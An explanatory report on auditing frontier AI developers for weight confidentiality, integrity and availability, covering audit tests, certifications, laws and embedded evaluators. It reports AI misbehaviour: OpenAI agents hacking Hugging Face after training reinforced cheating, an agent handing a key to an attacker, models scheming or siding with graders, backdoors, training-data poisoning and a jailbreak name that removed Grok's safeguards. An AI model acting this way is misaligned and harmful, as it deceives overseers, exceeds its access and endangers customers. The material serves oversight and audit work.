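A developer must also be able to make a model unavailable, for example after discovering that it has a backdoor or helps with weapons. This may take longer when more sites and cloud companies serve the model, because the withdrawal isn't complete until the last one stops. If each of four cloud companies has a 95% chance of stopping within an hour, and they act independently, the chance that all four stop in that time is only about 81%.

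Anthropic's reliance on its own models makes withdrawing them harder. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, and the company also has a more capable model, called Model 2, that it uses only internally. Withdrawing either would disrupt the company's work, so the people whose work would be disrupted shouldn't make the decision alone.

Stopping a model abruptly can also cause harm, since an agent might be halfway through moving a customer's files. During the outage of November 13, some scheduled tasks that customers had given Claude ran more than two hours late and others never ran. A withdrawal plan should specify which tasks may finish, which must stop at once, and which older model takes over. It should also require the developer to keep a secure copy of the withdrawn weights, since investigators will need it. Withdrawing a model does not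 prevent someone who has already stolen a copy of the weights from using it.

### Testing all four

To recompute uptime, the auditor takes the raw request logs and calculates the share of requests that succeeded within the promised time, for each model, route and customer tier. Counting requests instead of minutes gives more weight to outages at busy hours. The logs can't be the only source, because they may omit requests that never reached the servers, which was the problem in OpenAI's July outage. The auditor can compare the logs with test requests sent from outside every minute. Relying on the status page would be a mistake, since Anthropic's was unreachable for some time on August 14 because of an invalid certificate.

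The auditor tries to exhaust a copy of the service that has no real customers by requesting extremely long answers. The auditor checks whether the service's caps stop those answers, whether the bill stays within the test customer's spending limit, and whether other test users' requests slow down.

To test failover, staff take one site offline at an agreed time while the auditor measures how long the others need to take over. Spare capacity matters most, because if two equal sites each run at 60% of capacity, neither can carry the combined 120%. The auditor should also check that the backup site serves the approved version of the model and runs all the filters, because staff can easily forget a rarely used site.

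To test whether checkpoints can be restored, the auditor picks one recent and one old checkpoint, has engineers restore both on spare machines, and checks their hashes against the records. Engineers then resume training for a few steps, because even an intact checkpoint can't be used without the matching code and settings. The auditor also uses an agent's account to try to delete a dummy job and a dummy checkpoint, neither of which the account has permission to delete.

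To test what happens when a filter fails, engineers crash it in a test environment, then make it respond too slowly, and finally turn on any setting that bypasses it. Each time, the auditor sends a harmless phrase that the filter is set to block, and records whether an answer comes back, whether the log shows the failure, and how soon someone responds. On the live service, the company can send the same phrase each day through every route, including the contractors' platforms. That daily check would have exposed Anthropic's May 2025 gap on the first day.

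The auditor times how long the company takes to withdraw a model. The company puts a harmless test model on every route it uses for real ones, and the auditor orders its withdrawal without warning, preferably at night. The auditor then keeps sending requests through every cloud company and internal tool until the last server stops answering. The measured time runs from the order to that point and includes any delay in getting approval, such as a three-hour wait for the person with authority to answer the phone.

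## Who audits a frontier developer, against what criteria and with what access

A customer could run very few of the tests in the preceding sections, because most need logs, live servers or training records. Outsiders therefore depend on whoever the developer lets in, currently two separate groups. Accounting and certification firms check security controls for corporate customers, while research organisations, mostly nonprofits, study how the models behave and whether the safeguards work. The two groups use different criteria, and a clean opinion from one is weak evidence about what the other examines.

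### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, often a year.

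The company describes the system that the accountant examines, and it decides which information counts as confidential. A SOC 2 report on a chat service could therefore cover customers' conversations thoroughly and omit a checkpoint on a research cluster. Processing integrity comes closest to covering model behaviour, because it requires processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It would suit the routing and compiler faults at Anthropic in 2025, but it would be much harder to apply to an answer about politics, because nobody can test whether the answer is accurate until the company defines "accurate".

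An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for identifying and managing its information-security risks. The company chooses the scope, then lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 does much the same for AI management, with 38 controls that include recording where data came from and testing AI systems. It sets no minimum standard for how AI systems behave, so in principle a company could test for sycophancy, record a poor result, decide to accept it, and keep its certificate.

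| | Weights | Training data | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Only if the company includes them in the system description | Only if the company includes it | Barely, through processing integrity |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Only if they are within the certified scope | Only if it is within the certified scope | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Indirectly | Yes, including its source and quality | The testing process, but not the result |

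Anthropic says it has SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and, since January 2025, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In 2025 it said its SOC 2 Type II report covered the API and the business versions of ChatGPT for every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Full SOC 2 reports normally go only to people who agree to keep them confidential, so the public can't see whether either company included its model weights in the system description.

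A sound audit report can still miss a weak point outside its scope. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has a SOC 2 Type I report. In February 2026, METR (2026) described the controls behind it, which included an allowlist of programs for staff computers and a rule restricting logins to approved devices. The next month, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held one of the organisation's keys. METR's controls on its own computers could do little to protect that server, and a flaw in the software silently turned off the login check. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had obtained the key by asking one of the agents for it, then used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks.

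### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers both integrity (modification) and confidentiality (transfer). "Unreleased" most sensibly means that the company hasn't published the weights, which would include those behind a paid service. A developer could argue that it has already released any model it sells, so an auditor should settle the definition before starting.

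SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that harms nobody does not meet that definition. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category comes closer to covering behavioural integrity.

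New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights whenever the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the text close to California's, so it also names confidentiality and integrity. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

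The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can sign a code of practice that fills in the details. The code's security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it mainly concerns confidentiality, although the suggested measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They have five days to report a serious breach such as theft of the weights, whether or not it injures anyone.

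None of these texts requires a developer to keep its model available to customers. That is reasonable because customers can negotiate uptime in a contract, while people harmed by a stolen model have no contract with the developer.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits every year from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The result of such an audit depends heavily on what the developer has promised. If one developer promises to stop "sophisticated insiders" and another expressly excludes them, as Anthropic does, the second could pass with weaker protection. The published summary should therefore state what the developer promised as well as whether it complied.

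A common set of controls would reduce this problem. NIST began work on one in August 2025 with a concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and one of the five proposed overlays was for AI developers. Overlays would give auditors more specific criteria for judging how a developer controls access to weights and changes to training data. They are less likely to help auditors assess model behaviour, because the underlying catalogue covers security and privacy.

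### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference explicit. Lead author Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. AAL-1 matched the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor examines the whole organisation, sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. AAL-4 requires continuous verification strong enough to rule out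 material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

Ruling out deception is a demanding standard. An auditor who hashes the weights on a server the company selected still has to trust that customers' requests go to servers with the same weights. To avoid relying on that trust, the auditor would have to independently identify every machine serving the model, then show that nobody changed the weights after the check.

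An audit finding can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They recommend combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and automated monitoring. For example, an auditor giving an opinion on the integrity of a service could name the signed manifest they checked, and the opinion would lapse when the company replaced that manifest. An opinion on how well managers respond to warnings would probably last longer.

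### What evaluators get to see

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

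In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

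| Assessor and host | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what falls into them. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. |
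| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |

OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report, so people with authority over the company will see any evidence withheld from the public.

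Under the rule about employees, Apollo could publish an engineer's claim that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm if it found the ignored alarms in the logs, which a good auditor would look for anyway. But if the engineer described a conversation that left no record, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined, according to its statement in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

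METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work. An auditor who helps fix a system shouldn't later certify it, because they would be checking their own work.

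All four projects at OpenAI are about behaviour and monitoring, and none of them is an audit of whether someone could steal the weights. That audit is a separate job that needs different people, even when evaluators already work inside the company.

### Why the finished model isn't enough

Access to training records matters because a developer can train visible misconduct out of a model without removing its cause. Apollo Research argues that a tendency to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the developer, may appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. It proposes access in three stages, first to intermediate checkpoints, then to the training data and practice tasks, and finally to the decisions the company made when it saw warning signs.

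Apollo's own experiment gives some support to the first stage. Apollo studied checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This shows behaviour can change a great deal within a run. But Apollo's argument that a test of the finished model would fail also requires the behaviour to become hidden afterwards, which the experiment doesn't show.

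An agreed scope can also exclude the most important question. In August 2026 three investigators published an independent review with METR of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from roughly 1,300 transcripts. However, the scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so outsiders had only OpenAI's own analysis of that. MINT Research notes that this analysis found rising rates of complex cheating during a run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

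Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. An auditor who received only the final weights could not have discovered that Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors.

### How access limits an opinion

Financial auditors choose among four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts meet the standard, a qualified opinion means they meet it except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they don't meet it. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to decide should issue a disclaimer of opinion.

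Anthropic objected to the assessment that placed it at or below SL3 on the grounds that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This objection shows why assessors need the option to disclaim an opinion. An assessor without access could still give an adverse opinion on SL4, because Anthropic publicly excludes the attackers that level covers. To decide whether Anthropic met SL3, the assessor would need its permission settings and access records. With only published evidence, the assessor should disclaim an opinion on how well those controls worked. Lack of access therefore makes a favorable opinion much harder to give than an adverse one, so a company confident in its security has a reason to grant access.

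METR has already published something close to a qualified opinion. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate; for example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR based its agreement partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor should likewise judge the conclusion and the evidence separately, because a company that reaches the right conclusion from poor evidence can be wrong about its next model.

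Redactions raise a different problem, because the auditor has seen evidence that the reader hasn't. In an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the result as robust formal oversight. In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR had access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

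METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping other developers from learning anything that could speed them up. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would interpret it as METR did.

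Brundage and colleagues argue that confidential audits can earn public trust, because investors accept financial audits even though the auditors keep most of their evidence secret. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

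Her objection is strong when the audit covers a model's behaviour, but weak when it covers files. If an auditor reports that every sampled server had the approved hash, a reader loses little by not seeing the hashes, because another competent auditor would have reached the same answer. If the auditor reports that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, another competent auditor could read the same transcripts and disagree. Auditors should therefore resist redactions most strongly where the criteria are vaguest, because that is where readers lose the most from them.

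### The auditor as a way in

An assessor's copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft just as an extra serving site does. If each copy has the same independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a developer that holds one copy and gives copies to four assessors would raise its annual risk from 1% to 4.9%.

Hardly any of the tests require the auditor to have a copy of the weights. Without reading the weights, an auditor can check access records, try to take out a dummy file and have the developer's servers compute hashes. Backdoor scanners do need the weights, but they can run on the developer's machines. The auditor's accounts should be read-only on live systems, because otherwise someone who stole one could alter the model as well as copy it.

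Transcripts are harder to contain, because evaluators need them in bulk and they include the raw reasoning that a distiller wants. An assessor could easily collect more than the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as enough for a successful distillation attack. Apollo suggests keeping the transcripts on machines the developer controls and limiting outbound traffic.

In May 2026, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models targeted the evaluator METR. They probed its public systems, used stolen passwords to try to log in and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished data. The database contained some sensitive model outputs that METR had put there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no indication that the attackers had discovered it.

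METR limits what any one leak could reveal. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and even they refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Since the two incidents, METR has also separated its public systems from its internal ones, made its credentials expire sooner and set up alerts for unusual key use. A developer should check these controls before granting access, as it would for any other supplier with sensitive data.

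Running the whole test on the developer's machines protects the weights but exposes the auditor's questions, which the developer could then train on. In 2026 AVERI, Google and several partners tried to protect both the weights and the questions by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read.

Google supplied encrypted weights, AVERI supplied encrypted prompts from an unused set, and only AVERI decrypted the answers. Both sides approved the code in advance and used hardware attestation to confirm that the enclave was running it. Some of the code was secret, so the design let hidden sections call only approved functions that had no network access. Those sections couldn't send out the prompts, so AVERI could accept them without reading them.

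The pilot fell somewhat short of this design. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent because it couldn't inspect or restrict all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The computing overhead was below 5%, but the legal agreements and code reviews took much more effort. The model was also small enough for a single GPU, so the method isn't ready for the largest models. AVERI published no score for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about the model's safety.

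### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts model credits from several of them. A developer also donated the credits that METR's attacker used.

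Free credits are less worrying than fees, because an evaluator can't keep them as profit and needs them to test the model. They still make the evaluator's work somewhat dependent on the developer, which can withdraw them. Unpaid work also won't scale easily to compulsory annual audits. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that the audited company may pay its auditor but not choose it. That rule would remove the main incentive for leniency, the hope of being hired again.

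Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body modeled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Waiting periods could be difficult to keep to, because most people who know enough to audit a frontier training run work for a frontier developer, have recently left one, or might like to join one.

### A one-year audit plan

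The plan depends on the auditor getting the access listed in the fourth column. If the company refuses it, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on that requirement instead of signing a milder opinion.

| Requirement | Criterion | Main evidence | Access needed | Strongest opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of weights | A second person approves every access beforehand, and staff stop a large transfer before a usable copy gets out. | The year's complete access records, a dummy-file transfer and a red team's findings | Permission settings, logs and an inventory of copies, but no weights | The access controls worked all year. The defences held against a team of the stated size, and the logs contain no sign of theft. |
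| Confidentiality of use and outputs | Each key reaches only permitted models, and the company detects bulk copying before 10,000 transcripts. | Trials of every type of key, and a coordinated set of test accounts | The list of keys, and permission to imitate a distiller | The keys reached only permitted models when tested, and the company caught the copying patterns tried. |
| File and service integrity | Live servers use the approved weights, prompts and settings, and answers stay within the agreed distance of a reference copy. | Recomputed hashes, attempts to load unapproved files, traced changes and scored answers | Live servers, signed manifests and a reference copy | The sampled servers held the approved files, and the sampled answers matched the approved model within the stated tolerance. |
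| Integrity of training data | Every dataset has a recorded source and an approval for each change. | Traced samples, training logs and harmless test documents sent through the filters | Raw data, the ledger and a copy of the pipeline | The records are complete within a stated error rate, and the filters catch poison resembling the test documents. No opinion on whether the data contain other poison. |
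| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its published specification, and failing a release test can stop a launch. | Test results with the worst transcripts, the audit team's success at finding planted quirks, and a comparison of tested with actual situations | Internal models, checkpoints, raw reasoning and training environments | In the situations tested, violations of each rule were below a stated rate. No opinion on behaviour that appears only with an unknown trigger. |
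| Availability | The service meets its limits for uptime and longest outage, staff can restore checkpoints and withdraw a model in time, and filters examine every request they should. | Raw request logs, outside test requests, timed drills and a daily test phrase on every route | Logs, spare machines and a copy of the service | The service met its targets for the year, the drills succeeded on the dates tested, and the filters responded on every known route. |

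## Which requirement comes first: the case for each

An auditor can give a separate opinion on each requirement, but a developer has to pay for all of them from one budget and choose between them when they conflict. A second site, for instance, can make outages rarer but theft more likely. Saying that one requirement comes first can mean that its failure would cause the largest loss, that its protection falls furthest short of what it needs, or that the next dollar spent on it would prevent the most harm.

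A developer can get a different answer to each of these questions. The table uses invented figures for a company deciding where to spend another $10 million.

| Requirement | Loss from one failure | Controls in place, out of 40 needed | Failures expected per year, without and with the extra spending | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | $50 billion | 30 | 0.020 and 0.019 | $50 million |
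| Integrity | $20 billion | 10 | 0.010 and 0.007 | $60 million |
| Availability | $25 million | 38 | 6 and 2 | $100 million |

In this case, a theft would be the worst single event, and integrity is missing the most controls. But the company would avoid the most harm by spending the money on outages, because they are frequent and easy to prevent, even though each one is small.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. An essay from the Institute for Progress argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. If nine-tenths of the integrity losses in the table fell on other people, the company would be spending $10 million to avoid $6 million of its own losses. It would have no financial reason to do so, even though total losses would fall by $60 million. A government and a shareholder could therefore agree on every figure in the table and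 still rank the requirements differently.

### Confidentiality: nobody can take a copy back

The first argument for confidentiality is that theft is permanent. A company can change a leaked password or replace altered weights, but it can't disable a thief's copy of the model. The thief also gets the model without its classifiers and can use further training to remove refusals built into the weights. Some of the people who want the weights work for states with very large budgets.

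The first two premises are solid, but the evidence for the third is less direct. Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese developers copied Claude by collecting its answers suggests demand for Claude's abilities. But those developers are companies, and collecting answers is much easier than stealing a model's weights.

There are probably more potential thieves than potential saboteurs. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of the main attackers on a model's integrity, because tampering pays less than stealing weights or holding data to ransom. States and insiders might steal a model or tamper with it.

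One objection is that the thief gains only a few months. The best freely downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, so anyone willing to wait can get a similar model for free. This greatly reduces the commercial loss, but it is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because defenders need those months to prepare. A theft of Mythos Preview in its first week would have ended Anthropic's control over who could use its hacking ability. The lag is also usually measured against released models, and Anthropic has a more capable one that it uses only internally, so stealing that model could gain a thief more time.

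A thief can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). For a model on public sale, this is a good reason not to spend everything on guarding the weights file. But distillation copies only part of a model's ability, and it doesn't work on an unreleased model unless the thief obtains that model's answers.

A further objection is that weights lose value as better models arrive. If the commercial value of a model halves every h months, its value after t months is

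V(t) = V(0) × 2^(−t/h)

With h = 6, weights stolen a year after training are worth a quarter of their original value. A developer should therefore guard its newest weights most closely, including checkpoints from unfinished runs. The danger to the public doesn't decline in the same way, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as helpful after its successor comes out. Its theft stops mattering only when an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, so this objection also depends on how far behind the open models are. A thief who still has access to the network can also steal the successor.

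The case for putting confidentiality first is very strong for a new model with a dangerous ability, but weak for an old model that open models have overtaken.

### Integrity: one change, many customers

One argument for putting integrity first is that a developer may never discover the tampering, since a backdoored model can pass all its usual tests. The same weights also serve every customer, so a single change affects banks, government agencies and software companies at once. The newest argument is that models now help build their successors, so tampering with one model could also compromise later ones.

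Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing supports this last premise. The company says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warns that misaligned behaviour could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that this has happened.

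An experiment by Anthropic researchers, which Banerjee describes in an essay, shows one way a model could pass a trait to another through training data. The researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. This worked only when both models came from the same base model. A developer that trains a new version of a model on the old version's output could pass on a flaw in the same way, and no reviewer would find it by reading the data. A developer that starts again with a new base model may avoid this.

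The security specialist Bruce Schneier has argued for years that integrity deserves more attention. AIwire (2017) reported that he worried less about a hacker stealing his blood type from a hospital's records than about one changing it, which could make a transfusion go wrong. He was also more concerned about someone disabling a car's brakes than about someone listening to the passengers. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier (2025) told anyone building an AI system that integrity was their "biggest security problem", and in *Integrity in a World of AI* he also calls it the most elusive of the three requirements.

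The blood-type example is persuasive about systems that act on their data. Someone may ignore bad advice from a chatbot with a hidden fault, but an agent with the same fault may already have deleted the files or paid the invoice. However, the example understates the importance of confidentiality for a frontier developer, because stolen weights are a working tool that the thief can use on anyone, while a stolen blood type is an embarrassing fact about one person.

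Schneier's argument also depends on a broad definition. He says data has integrity only if it is correct from collection to deletion. Stickers that make a car misread a road sign are therefore an integrity attack, and so are malicious instructions hidden in a web page that a model reads. Most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks under this definition, as he says, but neither of these examples alters the weights. Clive Robinson, a commenter on his blog, objected that false data still has integrity if it arrives unchanged. Either definition is usable, but the number of attacks a definition covers doesn't show how much harm they do.

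### The argument from neglect

Banerjee and Aarne make a different claim, which is about the gap between need and practice. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to provide availability, because outages cost them revenue and customers.
2. Confidentiality receives growing attention, and RAND's report on weights describes both the attackers and the defences, though companies haven't fully implemented it.
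3. Integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance.
4. Integrity failures could nevertheless do serious damage to national security.
5. Government and industry should therefore give integrity more attention than they do now.

The conclusion can be true even if theft would cause the larger loss, so someone who puts confidentiality first for that reason can still accept it.

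The third step shows a shortage of frameworks, not necessarily of protection. Requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights makes them harder to alter as well as to copy. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a single security goal of preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of the company's models. The gap is therefore probably smaller for the weights file than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. It is much larger for training data, because a poisoned public web page reaches the developer without passing through any of the controls on the weights.

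The first step raises the question of why the market doesn't reward integrity too. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent integrity failures. However, customers notice an outage within seconds, while they may never trace a bug in their software to a backdoor in the model that wrote it. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. This weak incentive explains the neglect of integrity better than the lack of a framework does, and it suggests that publishing a framework wouldn't be enough.

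### How much do the missing cases matter?

The main objection to putting integrity first is that there are few known cases of sabotage. Banerjee himself can name only two public examples of states sabotaging each other's technology programmes, neither involving an AI model: the flawed nuclear designs that the CIA passed to Iran, and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

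The evidence on poisoning is also mixed. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models. A preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot responses and attributed it mainly to a lack of reliable sources on obscure topics. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed a model through its training data. He considers the case for backdoors somewhat stronger. Grok 4 trained on posts from X that were full of Pliny the Liberator's tricks for bypassing safeguards, and afterwards a prompt invoking Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Nobody appears to have intended this, but it shows what a deliberate attack could do.

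Banerjee replies that successful sabotage is the kind of attack least likely to become public. That is true, but there would also be no public cases if no sabotage had happened. Suppose each attack on a frontier developer has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that n attacks have all stayed secret is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% for five attacks and about 1% for twenty. At that rate, the lack of public cases is decent evidence against many attacks but very weak evidence against a few. Even a few could do widespread harm, since one altered model can serve millions of people.

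With a backdoor, an attacker also has to trade reach against secrecy. Banerjee doubts that the backdoor in his and Aarne's scenario, which adds bugs to any American software, would survive testing before release, because it would activate so often. One that activates only on an obscure variable name would be easier to hide but would affect only software containing that name. Attackers can partly overcome this limit by planting the name in systems they have already broken into. That would help against chosen targets but fall far short of compromising a whole economy. A secret loyalty could in principle have both reach and secrecy, but Banerjee thinks models can't yet scheme on someone's behalf, so this part of the case is about the near future.

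Another objection, that the developer can recover by going back to a clean checkpoint, holds only if the developer knows that something is wrong and which checkpoint is clean. This worked for Anthropic, which found a fault in a dataset and restarted the training run from before that dataset was used. Editing the weights directly usually makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text, which shows up in a comparison with the last checkpoint, but poisoned data may not have this effect. Banerjee adds that developers may be moving too fast to make even this easy comparison.

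Restoring the model also doesn't fix what it has already produced. A coding model that answers 10 million requests a day and adds an exploitable bug to one answer in 100,000 would add about 27,000 bugs in nine months. Those bugs would stay in customers' software after the developer replaced the model. If the developer had used the model to write training data, it would have to find and discard that data as well. Schneier lists recovery from an integrity breach as an open research question.

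Restoring a clean checkpoint therefore works well if the developer finds the fault before release, but poorly a year later, when the damage is nearly as permanent as that from a theft.

### Availability: the loss that arrives first

An outage costs money from the first minute. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026), or about $5 million an hour. A large part of that revenue comes from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that losing even one of them could hurt its finances, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It also warns that a shortage of computing power could leave it unable to train competitive models or "adequately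 serve our customers".

These figures put an upper limit on the direct loss from outages. In the 90 days to August 26, claude.ai was down for 13.8 hours. If the whole company had earned nothing during those hours, it would have lost about $70 million, or 0.64% of its revenue for the period. The real loss was probably much smaller, since subscribers pay by the month and many people resend their requests later. Losing a large customer because of repeated outages would cost far more.

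Market pressure will make a developer's chat service reliable, but not necessarily its safety filters. The usual objection to ranking availability first, that outages are visible, reversible and already punished by the market, is largely right about the service customers pay for. It doesn't apply to safeguards, because no customer complained during the eleven months when Anthropic's biology filters weren't running on its contractors' traffic.

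Engineers who run industrial control systems, such as those in power grids and chemical plants, often put availability first and confidentiality last. They do this because a chemical reaction continues when its controller stops, so losing control can injure people within minutes, while old valve readings are of little use to a thief. Frontier developers are in nearly the opposite position. Their model weights are among the most valuable files a thief could steal, and a language model that stops usually just leaves a question unanswered.

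If a hospital or a grid operator relied on Claude for decisions that couldn't wait, an outage could kill people, and availability would deserve a much higher rank there. Even so, the operator can prepare for an outage by keeping a second system or a person ready to take over, but it can't do much about a stolen model.

Outages can also result from a failure of another requirement. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world and disrupted major airlines. Passengers experienced a loss of availability, but SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Schneier called it an integrity failure in a March 2026 talk, since the update was wrong and no attacker was involved. A developer that ranks the requirements by the symptoms in its incident log will attribute losses to availability that better checks on its updates would have prevented.

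### A survey of twelve professionals

There is little data on how people who work with these systems rank the three. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals in security or machine learning to rate their concern about each part of the triad from 1 to 5. The respondents considered confidentiality and integrity more crucial than availability for data going into machine-learning models. The paper gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether confidentiality or integrity ranked higher. The study also surveyed 15 students but didn't ask them about the triad.

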